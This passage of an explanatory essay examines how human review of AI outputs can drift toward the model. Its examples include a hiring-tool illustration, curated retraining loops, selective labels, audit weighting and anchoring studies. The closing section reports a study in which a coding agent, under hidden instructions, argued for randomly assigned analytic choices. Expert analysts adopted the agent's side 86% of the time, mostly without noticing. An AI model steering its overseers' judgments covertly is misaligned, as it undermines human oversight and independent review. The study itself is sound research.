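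The verifier's strictness affects only the speed of convergence. Similarly, when reviewers supply every label in the linear illustration, their dependence affects only how fast the tool reaches 2 points. When the managers supply some of the labels, as in the running example, reviewer dependence also changes the end point.

The experiments follow the theory fairly closely. In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the estimate converged to the verifier's belief instead of the true weights. Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% that a second model rated most realistic. It scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator with access to all 60,000 real images. Without a filter, quality collapsed, and with weakly trained verifiers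 the gains stopped early or reversed. All the verifiers were software that applied the same standard in every round.

### When reviewers pick a favourite

Many review interfaces don't ask whether an output is acceptable. They show several and ask which is best. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, show that this leads somewhere else. In their model, a person sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x_k$ with probability

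$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}},$$

where $r$ is a score for how much people like an output. The next version trains only on the picks. The average reward (measured as $e^{r}$) rises with every round until only the highest-scoring outputs remain and all other variety is gone.

Suppose the hiring company also has a tool that drafts job advertisements, and reviewers slightly prefer a brisk tone, by 0.1 on this scale. They would pick a brisk draft over a plain one 52.5% of the time. If they choose from a large number of drafts in every round, the odds of a brisk draft grow by about 10.5% per round. A tool that starts with equal numbers of both would be writing more than 99% brisk advertisements after 50 rounds. Under the linear model, the reviewers' small bias would have stayed small. So a company that wants to keep some variety has a reason to ask reviewers to judge each case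 separately instead of picking a favourite.

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) model people who disagree with each other and are inconsistent, as real people are, and find that the system still converges. If it trains only on the outputs people pick, however, a small change in their preferences can lead to a very different end point. Mixing in a fixed set of reference data prevents this by making the end point unique and stable, provided the reference data make up more than $1 - 1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of outputs people choose among. That threshold is half for two outputs and three quarters for four. Smaller shares may also work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

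Reference data protect less well against people who try to mislead the model. In the image experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not stop malicious picks from pulling the model away from what users wanted.

### Models that learn from one another

In these results the model learns from its own outputs and from people, but not from other models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that also train on each other's output. Each has its own users, who pick the outputs they prefer. If both models train on a large enough share of real data, they settle at a stable point. But giving one model more human-curated data can leave it less aligned with its own users.

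Let $J$ be the average reward that the first model's users get from it at the stable point, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\lambda$ the share of curated data in its training. The effect of slightly more curation is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\big\langle \nabla_{\theta} J,\; S\,v \big\rangle.$$

The vector $v$ is the direction in which the curated data alone would push the model, and $\nabla_{\theta} J$ is the direction that would please its users most. The matrix $S$ describes how a push changes after passing through the other model and back. Curation helps if the two directions still roughly agree after that change, and does harm if they point in opposite directions.

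Zhang and colleagues give an example with a model that writes captions and another that turns captions into images. The curated captions push the first model one unit towards a property its users want and one unit away from a second property. After the images have influenced the captions, the wanted property is half a unit lower than it was at the start. With the paper's figures, repeated retraining would never settle at that point, because errors in one direction grow about 1.6-fold with each pass through both models. A loop that settles can show the same reversal. If each unit lost on the second property lowers the wanted one by 1.5 units through the images' influence on the captions, the net effect is again $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$.

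An experiment with two image generators is better evidence. A formula simulated users who preferred warm colours from one model and cool colours from the other. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of curated data for the warm model from 50% to 60%. This improved the model's score when no more than 30% of its artificial data came from the other model, but lowered it in a setting where more than 30% did. The score fell because the two sets of preferences conflicted, so the result isn't evidence against review where everyone applies the same standard. A shortlisting tool could face such a conflict if applicants used a writing assistant that learned from successful CVs, but the experiments didn't test anything like this.

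### When preferences follow the outputs

Glickman and Sharot's participants took on the bias of the network they worked with. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, ask where such learning leads if it continues for many rounds. They describe users' taste as a vector $w_t$, and users like an output better the more closely its features match that vector. After each round, taste moves a small step $c$ towards the average features of what the model now produces, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$:

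$$w_{t+1} = (1-c)\,w_t + c\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

(If the result is longer than one unit, they shorten it to that length.)

When the model trains only on what users pick, an early advantage can become permanent. Wei and colleagues prove that if one type of output is common enough at the start, and users' taste is close enough to it, all other types die out at a steady rate. The theorem applies only if that type already makes up more than three quarters of the output.

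The simulations suggest that much less can be enough. In one, an image generator began by producing ten kinds of picture in about equal numbers, and its simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes. After 20 rounds, more than 95% of its pictures showed aeroplanes. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead.

Reference data changed the outcome. When 90% of each round's training data was drawn evenly from real pictures of all ten kinds, the shares stayed nearly equal whichever preference the users started with. A theorem guarantees that the system reaches the same end point from any start if enough of the data is reference data, but the threshold is very high. Even if users are almost indifferent, more than five sixths of the data must be reference data, and for users as choosy as the simulated ones, nearly all of it must be. The experiments show that the system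 can be stable far below that threshold.

The linear illustration gives a similar result. Suppose the managers' own gap drifts towards the tool's until the two are equal, while the reviewers' standard stays fixed. The tool's gap then ends at the reviewers' 2 points however few labels they supply, although this may take a long time. Without reviewers or reference data, the system's final gap depends on where it started.

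If reference data determine the end point, a company can choose them to aim for a particular one. Wei and colleagues use optimisation to find the cheapest reference data that keep chosen kinds of output above a minimum share. In their test, four protected kinds of picture, all expensive to collect, each had to make up at least 8% of the output. An even mix of reference data failed when it made up half of the training data, because the four shares fell to between 5.9% and 7.7%, but it succeeded at 80%. An optimised mix met the target with 33% of the training data and cost about a third less than the even mix at 80%.

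The designed mix worked because it was deliberately uneven, and a company steering a shortlisting tool with few reference labels would need to skew them in a similar way. In the linear illustration, if reference labels made up 20% of the total, they would have to favour older applicants by 20 points to bring the final gap to zero. The company would be adding a second bias to cancel the managers' bias, and the tool would start to favour older applicants if the managers became less biased. The company could instead collect more reference labels or reduce the managers' gap directly.

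### Where real review departs from the models

The linear illustration assumes that the tool reproduces the gap in its training data, as the more stable models in *Data Feedback Loops* nearly did. Suppose instead that the company retrains the tool from scratch each quarter on only that quarter's labels, and the tool exaggerates the gap in those labels by a fifth. With blind review of 20% of the cases, the end point is about 10.2 points instead of 7.3, so the exaggeration cancels the whole benefit of the review.

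Reviewers' standards also change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that people revised their criteria while grading language model outputs, because they needed to see outputs to work out what they wanted. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) measured a slower change in votes comparing pairs of unchanged language models. Of 18 models, 17 received significantly more "both are bad" verdicts over time, with an average rise of 1.4 percentage points a month. In the linear illustration, if the blind reviewers' own gap grew from 2 points to 5, the final gap would rise from 7.3 points to 8.3.

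Having people judge the same items again can reveal this kind of change. In the voting study, the average rise fell to 0.19 points a month after researchers subtracted the trend on other unchanged pairs. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar correction, based on a control idea that participants rated in both rounds. The hiring company could ask its reviewers to score the same set of old applications every quarter. That would show whether their standards had changed, but not whether the original standards were right.

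Measuring a single gap also misses most of what can go wrong. A tool that chose applicants at random would have no gap between age groups but would be useless. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* warns that some updating methods guarantee better average performance over several years, but the updated model may still be worse for some groups or at some times. When Hardt extends the theory to many quantities, the feedback strength becomes a matrix, and a change in one quantity can alter the end points of others. Reviewers who watch only the age gap might therefore reduce it while the tool becomes harsher towards people with career breaks.

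Only reviews that reach the training data count toward $p$. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues that monitoring a model is not enough unless the results are used to update it. If the company's reviewers check a fifth of the shortlists and phone the managers with corrections, but nobody stores those corrections as labels, some applicants are treated more fairly. However, $p$ is still zero, and the tool still ends at the managers' 10 points.

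## Which cases reach the reviewers

In the linear illustration, the reviewers relabelled a random share of the managers' decisions. A company can also send reviewers cases that users complain about, those where the model was unsure or disagreed with the user, and those where a mistake would be serious. Reviewers can correct only what they see, and several of these methods rarely select cases that show the habits users share.

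### What complaints leave out

Managers complain when a shortlist looks wrong to them, so the company will soon hear about it if the tool suggests drivers without a licence. But if the tool ranks applicants over fifty too low, a manager who would have done the same will see nothing wrong with the shortlist.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the tool makes 10,000 decisions. In 500 of them it makes an error the managers would also make, and in another 300 it makes an error they dislike. The managers report 5% of the shared errors and 60% of the disliked ones.

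| | Shared errors | Disliked errors | Shared errors as a proportion of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 500 | 300 | 62.5% |
| Complaint queue | 25 | 180 | 12% |
| Random audit of 500 decisions (on average) | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |

The complaints would lead the company to think the shared errors were a minor problem. If reviewers corrected every reported case, no complaints would be left, but 595 errors would remain, 80% of them shared.

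The people affected can help by complaining, because they don't necessarily share the users' habits, but each of them sees only one case. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple rule that the Dutch Executive Agency for Education used between 2012 and 2023 to decide which students' grants looked suspicious. The agency scored more than 350,000 students by type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. The rule's indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years.

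Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students won one in four court cases over reclaimed grants, and that 98% of all these cases involved students with a migration background. A single appeal could not show that pattern. The minister withdrew the risk profiles and told the agency to check a random sample instead.

### Doubt, disagreement and high stakes

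A model is usually least confident about applicants near the cut-off. Reviewing those cases finds close calls, where even a small bias can change the result, but misses confident errors. Shared habits tend to produce confident errors. For example, if managers reject nearly everyone with a career gap, the labels are consistent and the model is likely to reject these applicants with high confidence.

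*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) looks for biased decisions directly. The software changes an applicant's protected attributes, and features closely tied to them, to those of the favoured group. It then scores the applicant again and flags the decision if the outcome changes. On census records standing in for job applications, reviewing the top-ranked 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when group membership guided the review. "Harmed" here means that the software's own test changed a rejection into an acceptance, so the result doesn't show how many unfair decisions the method would find in practice. The method also misses any proxy that nobody has listed, such as a career gap that stands in for sex.

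Reviewers can find errors that only the user or the system made by checking cases where the two disagree, such as when a manager overrides a suggestion. They can't find shared errors this way, and retraining the system on managers' responses makes shared errors more common. There is also no response to compare when the manager never saw the applicant.

The cases reviewers never see can matter most. For *Who Is the Regression About* (2026), people read 650 LinkedIn records without relying on the labels assigned by Qwen, a language model. They found 73 cases that the model had missed and 14 that it had wrongly flagged. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the statistical analysis that used the labels (90% interval: 57% to 99%), and the paper recommended auditing more of the unflagged records. When the researchers added a rule based on location, the misses' share fell to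 about half, and the recommendation changed to auditing both flagged and unflagged records. Similarly, a hiring company that reviews only its shortlists would find unsuitable candidates but miss suitable ones who were left off.

Reviewing high-stakes decisions makes sense when one mistake could do great harm. But it misses small errors that add up over thousands of routine applications, and somebody has to decide which errors count as serious. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can depend on that decision. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record race. Much of the disparity arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes.

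The researchers simulated two ways of selecting these claimants, holding the total number of audits fixed. Selecting those who had overclaimed the most in refundable credits led to audits of 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of others. Selecting those who had underreported the most tax of any kind reversed the disparity, with audits of 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of others. The researchers could run the simulation because the IRS also audits some taxpayers at random, which gave them nearly 72,000 randomly selected cases.

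### What a random audit costs

On average, a random audit finds each kind of error in proportion to its frequency, provided the reviewers recognise it. In the invented example, an audit of 500 decisions would find 25 shared errors on average, and usually between 16 and 34. Shared errors would usually make up 48% to 77% of the errors found, still far above the 12% in the complaint queue. Halving the width of that range would take roughly four times as many decisions.

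Rare errors cost more to detect. If a fraction $f$ of decisions contains a certain error, the number of random checks needed to find at least one with probability $P$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)},$$

rounded up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether researchers still understand what AI produces for them, gives the figure for a failure rate of 25%: 17 audits provide a 99% chance of finding a failure. By the same formula, an error in one decision out of 100 requires 459 checks, and one in 1,000 about 4,600. At 15 minutes a file, that last audit would take 1,150 hours, and a single discovery would not establish a pattern.

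The paper suggests auditing some cases because they show signs of risk and choosing others by random or stratified sampling. In a stratified audit, reviewers draw cases at random from each group, so the hiring company could take 250 files from applicants over fifty, even if few of them apply. The IRS uses a stratified random sample for its research audits, but these made up only about 2% of its audits for 2014, partly because examiners go through each return almost line by line.

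Even a modest random sample can help outsiders check a system. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes data on 6,129 people whom Sweden's social insurance agency investigated over a benefit for parents of sick children. A model selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random. Journalists obtained the data from the supervisory agency and used them to test the model for bias. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the social insurance agency suspended the model after the data protection authority intervened.

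### When the right answer is missing

A random tax audit can usually establish what a taxpayer owed. A reviewer who is randomly assigned a rejected job application can reread the file but can't find out how the applicant would have done in the job. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. For example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge grants bail. Without outcomes, the hiring company's audit measures how often its reviewers disagree with the tool, and the reviewers may be wrong.

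Evidence is missing for only one kind of disagreement between software and human decision-makers. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls comparing software with human loan officers in microlending, the business of making very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the software would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but there were no such records when the software would have approved a loan that an officer refused.

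Suppose a new version of the shortlisting tool would accept 600 applicants whom the company turned down. If all 600 are unsuitable, the new version makes 600 mistakes that the company avoided. If all are suitable, it avoids 600 mistakes that the company made. The company's records don't rule out either case.

Testing only on accepted people doesn't solve this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 review, cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved borrowers gives a misleading picture of its accuracy and fairness across all applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls training on accepted cases alone a "naive solution" and studies the harder case where the model also changes the population it is used on.

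### When earlier finds direct the search

Missing outcomes do more damage when past discoveries determine where people look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day, the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

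If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the initial balls, so the police never learn that the districts are equal. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, all patrols eventually go to B.

Residents' crime reports weaken the effect, because they don't depend on where the police go. In an example with two districts of Oakland, 56.7% of patrols should go to the busier one, but the model sends them all there if it uses only crimes that patrols discover. If residents' reports have equal weight, the paper's formula gives about 60%, assuming that residents report crime at its true rate. Managers' complaints would be a poor substitute for such reports, since managers report some kinds of error far more often than others.

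The paper's correction discards a larger share of the discoveries from places that police visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to A, it discards 90% of the crimes police discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, the corrected predictions kept fluctuating around the right split.

Review can create the same kind of runaway feedback loop. If a company assigns reviewers to departments based on how many errors they have already found in each, a small difference between departments could eventually lead them to spend all their time on one.

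### Learning about rejected cases

The most direct remedy is to accept some people whom the tool would reject and see what happens. The company could choose them at random or favour those about whom the model is least certain. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two algorithms on applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. One selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other used an optimistic estimate of that chance, so between two applicants with the same prediction, it preferred the one whose prediction was less certain.

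| Selection for interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who are hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction alone | 4.2% | 32% |
| Prediction with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

On these figures, exploration led to five fewer hires per hundred interviews than prediction alone, but still did much better than the recruiters. The study used past applications, though, and the firm knew the outcomes only of people it had interviewed, so the researchers had to estimate the rest from interviewees with similar records. Being hired also reflects the firm's own judgment. For a small group of employees with performance ratings, the algorithms' scores matched those ratings better than the scores of a model that imitated recruiters.

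An unnecessary interview does little harm, but releasing defendants or withholding treatment at random could injure people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) acknowledges that using a policy to learn may be infeasible where decisions have serious consequences. Even in hiring, if interview places are limited, giving one to a randomly chosen applicant takes it from someone else.

When decision-makers differ in leniency, researchers can fill in some missing outcomes without a new experiment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that one decision-maker might have labeled a case that another left unlabeled. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, starts with the cases that the most lenient decision-maker accepted. The model rejects the riskiest of these until it is as strict as another decision-maker, and the researchers then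 compare the two failure rates.

Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers works best if cases reach them at random, as they did at the firm in *Hiring as Exploration*. Applicants chosen by strict screeners there did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict screeners were not spotting talent missing from the records. If no manager interviews people with long career gaps, though, the comparison provides no information about them. D'Amour describes a newer method, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, that combines outcomes from both groups in a randomised trial. It narrows the range of possible results for an AI system acting alone, but can't reduce it to a single figure.

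Expert consensus can fill the gaps without an experiment. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' consistent judgments as labels where outcomes are missing. In simulations based on child-welfare screening, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* found that combining such judgments with observed outcomes performed best in every case except the method's known failure mode. Relying on consensus is risky when experts share the same errors. If the managers all reject applicants over fifty, the method would label those applicants unsuitable.

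### Why reviewed cases need weights

Suppose the company reviews all 205 complaints and a random 500 of the other 9,795 decisions. On average, the reviewers find 49 shared errors (25 from complaints and 24 from the audit) and 186 disliked errors (180 from complaints and 6 from the audit). If the company adds these cases to the training data as they are, shared errors make up 21% of the errors added, compared with 62.5% of the errors across all 10,000 decisions.

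The standard correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimated number of errors of one kind is

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $S$ is the set of reviewed cases, $y_i$ is 1 if case $i$ contains that kind of error and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the case reached a reviewer. Each complaint has a weight of 1, because the company reviewed them all. Each case from the audit has a weight of 9,795/500, or about 19.6. The weighted totals then average 500 shared and 300 disliked errors. Giving the cases the same weights in training stops the complaint queue from dominating the update. (The policing correction does the same job by discarding cases instead of weighting them.)

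The difference can be large in real audits. In *Who Is the Regression About*, the reviewers found about five misses for every false positive, but the estimated ratio across all the records was 21 to one.

The weights also magnify mistakes, because one wrong label in the company's random audit counts as much as nearly 20 labels from the complaint queue. The audited files therefore deserve the most careful review.

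If the company relies on past outcomes instead of a planned audit, it also has to estimate the chance that each case received a label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results only if the recorded features explain who received a label, apart from chance, and if every kind of case had some chance of receiving one. The shortlisting tool violates the second condition if it never shows managers anyone with a long career gap. No weighting of the labelled cases can represent those applicants, so the company has to seek them out.

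## How far reviewers follow the output they are checking

A random audit can select the right cases for review, but it doesn't make reviewers' judgments independent of the tool. If the hiring company's reviewers see the tool's score when they open an application, the score may affect their verdict, and the labels they send back would then partly repeat its output. Anchoring and automation bias make this likely. Recent experiments on labelling and data analysis give an idea of how far reviewers' judgments move, though none of them studied the selection of job applicants.

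### Why reviewers follow

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whether or not it comes from a machine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. People who start from somebody else's figure tend to adjust it instead of working out their own, and they often stop adjusting too soon. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices influenced their valuations as much as they influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgment.

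In automation bias, someone who trusts a tool to find problems may stop looking for them, and so miss whatever the tool misses. The Transmitter also reports a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the software. One plausible explanation is that they assumed unmarked areas were clear. A reviewer in the hiring company might similarly skim an application because the tool gave it a low score.

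Anchoring and automation bias both raise reviewer dependence. Suppose the tool scores several applicants at 40 and a reviewer working alone would give them all 80. A reviewer who anchors might give each of them 60. A reviewer with automation bias might accept 40 for half of them without much thought and give the other half 80. The average is 60 in both cases, so dependence is 0.5. If the company records only a yes or a no, it can't tell the two patterns apart.

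### What happens to suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect on a task with several defensible answers. They recruited 410 people online and collected more than 7,000 annotations from them. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

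Each annotator worked under one of four conditions. A control group had no help, and the other three groups saw suggestions from GPT-4, a 2023 language model. One of these groups saw a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw the suggested answers highlighted.

The share of GPT-4's suggestions that people also chose rose sharply once they could see them:

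| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three forms of presentation. Results under the usual majority rule differed by only six percentage points between them, so it made little difference whether the list mentioned AI. This looks more like anchoring than special trust in machines, although annotators may have guessed where the unlabelled tags came from. Highlighting, however, produced the highest share of unanimous decisions, at 38%.

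The suggestions also changed what the results appeared to show about New Yorkers. Without them, annotators found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data. With the plain list, they found 19 in the same conversations, which turned a rare motive into one of the more common ones.

Annotators spent longer on each excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), though part of the increase may come from an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions. They also reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task when they had suggestions. On test questions with fairly clear answers, the failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between conditions. The annotators were evidently still reading the excerpts, so a company can't rule out dependence on suggestions by checking that its reviewers pay attention.

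The annotators were not specialists, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that such workers may be particularly easy to influence. The pattern also held with a second model, Llama 3.1, whose suggestions won a majority 65% of the time.

### When reviewed labels become the test

A company that wants to know how good its tool is needs labels to compare it with. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision, $P$, is the share of the tool's labels that the test labels confirm. Recall, $R$, is the share of the test labels that the tool finds. The score is

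$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the shortlisting tool marks 20 applicants as suitable, reviewers working alone also mark 20, and eight names appear on both lists. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.4. If the reviewers see the tool's choices first and then agree on 16 names, F1 rises to 0.8. The tool is exactly as good as before.

Schroeder and colleagues found a change of almost this size, using a weighted version of the score. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 across the 20 themes when compared with people who worked alone, and 0.79 when compared with people who had seen its suggestions. The score rose most for a theme about health education and support, from 0.20 to 0.76. For one theme, people's hopes for life after the pandemic, it was 0.81 in both comparisons.

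Some of that shift may have been improvement. Annotators working alone often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. The higher score is not evidence either way, because it would rise whether the suggestions were good or merely persuasive.

This matters for drift because a company may use its reviewers' labels to decide whether a new version is safe to release. Suppose it relabels a test set every quarter, with the current version's output on the reviewers' screens. In the linear illustration, where $b$ is the tool's unfair gap, $h$ the reviewers' own gap and $d$ their dependence, the test would show the tool exceeding its reviewers' standard by only

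$$b - \big[(1-d)h + db\big] = (1-d)(b-h).$$

Suppose reviewers have a gap of 2 points and a dependence of 0.8, and the tool's gap grows from 4 points to 7. The tool's real excess over the reviewers' standard grows from 2 points to 5, but the test shows it growing from 0.4 to 1. The test misses four fifths of the drift because the reviewers' labels have moved with the tool. A company that looked only at this comparison might conclude that review was working.

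Labelling the test set once and reusing the labels would keep the standard fixed, but the labels would still favour the version whose output the reviewers saw. If the reviewers accepted one of that version's mistakes, a later version that corrected it would lose points.

The usual checks on label quality don't expose this problem. Companies often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, but seeing the same suggestions is enough to make people agree more often. A second model is not necessarily an independent check either. Llama and GPT-4 had some labeling tendency in common that people working alone did not share. When Schroeder and colleagues tested Llama, it scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those people's labels.

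### Why edits don't prove independence

A company might hope to recognise independent reviewers by how much they change the output they check. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, recorded such changes in detail. In their study, 18 volunteers labelled events in surveillance-style videos, marking when each event began and ended, what it was and whether it was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five in which software had already proposed segments and labels. Six people labelled each of the 30 videos, and nobody saw the same one twice.

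The volunteers edited most of the proposed segments, leaving only 24.2% unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65%, relabelled 50% and split or merged 57%, often making more than one kind of change to the same segment. They also reversed the software's normal-or-abnormal classification in 32% of cases, but they deleted none of the segments.

These figures show that the volunteers didn't simply click "accept", but the software's proposals may still have anchored them, because people can revise every detail of a proposal while keeping its structure. Someone who moves the start of a segment by a second has still accepted that an event worth marking happened there. The volunteers may have deleted no segments because the software had found only real events, or because they seldom asked whether a segment should exist. Some may also have merged an unwanted segment into its neighbour. The edit records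 start from the software's proposals, so they can't show whether the volunteers overlooked events that the software missed.

Reviewers could edit every score and still mostly follow the tool. Suppose the tool gives an applicant 40, and a reviewer who would have given 80 on their own changes the score to 50. The company's records show a correction, but the reviewer has moved three quarters of the way from 80 to 40, a dependence of 0.75.

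Gutiérrez and colleagues found signs that the software both helped and influenced the volunteers. Average time per video fell by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146, unlike in the New York experiment. Agreement between pairs of volunteers rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical labelling. The volunteers converged mostly on timing. The spread in where they placed the end of an event fell by about 42%, while the variety of event labels hardly changed. This might be harmless, since two people who agree that a fight took place may have no real reason to differ over the second it ended. In 25 of the 30 videos, the volunteers' segments also became more coherent, according to a measure built on the same kind of image model as the software. That could reflect tidier work or movement towards the software's way of dividing up a scene.

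With 18 volunteers, the study could easily have missed a small shift in meaning, such as the gradual loss of an unusual but reasonable label. Its results are consistent with the tool mostly saving people the work of drawing boundaries. In a shortlist, though, the structure is the more important part, and a reviewer who reorders the top ten and replaces two names has still started from the tool's selection.

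### An agent with a random preference

The estate agents' denials suggest that experience is no guarantee against anchoring. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study from October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention achieves. The professionals used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend a farm advisory service to all members or discontinue it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3–4%, but it had not defined productivity.

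The analysts therefore had to make four choices, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- They could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs.
- They could compare how farms changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences) or compare their levels after adjusting for other differences.
- They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership.
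- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to affect whether it reached the threshold, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its assigned side, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

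The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when analysts had already chosen a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed.

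Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When explaining those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Slightly more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A written justification is therefore poor evidence of independent review. The hiring company's reviewers could give sensible reasons for every rejection and still have taken those reasons from the tool. However, repeating an argument doesn't prove that it changed somebody's mind, since people may borrow a good phrase for a decision they would have made anyway.

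The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. A separate coin flip determined whether it favoured extending or discontinuing the service, and the analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it. This difference falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069), and a study of 50 people can't measure an effect of that size precisely.

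By then, however, the earlier choices had already shaped the estimate on which the recommendation depended. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A hiring reviewer could be in a similar position, making the final decision after much of the judging has already happened, if the tool has determined which jobs count as relevant experience and how to summarise them.

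The researchers told the agent in this experiment to advocate for an option. They used one task with synthetic data and recruited analysts who knew the methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts were also producing work with the agent rather than checking a finished product, so their dependence on it may differ from that of a reviewer whose job is to find fault. But an agent can favour certain options without hidden instructions. According to KIberblick, an agent without an assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. A company whose reviewers all use the same model could mistake the model's bias for agreement among its staff.

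### Better work and less independence

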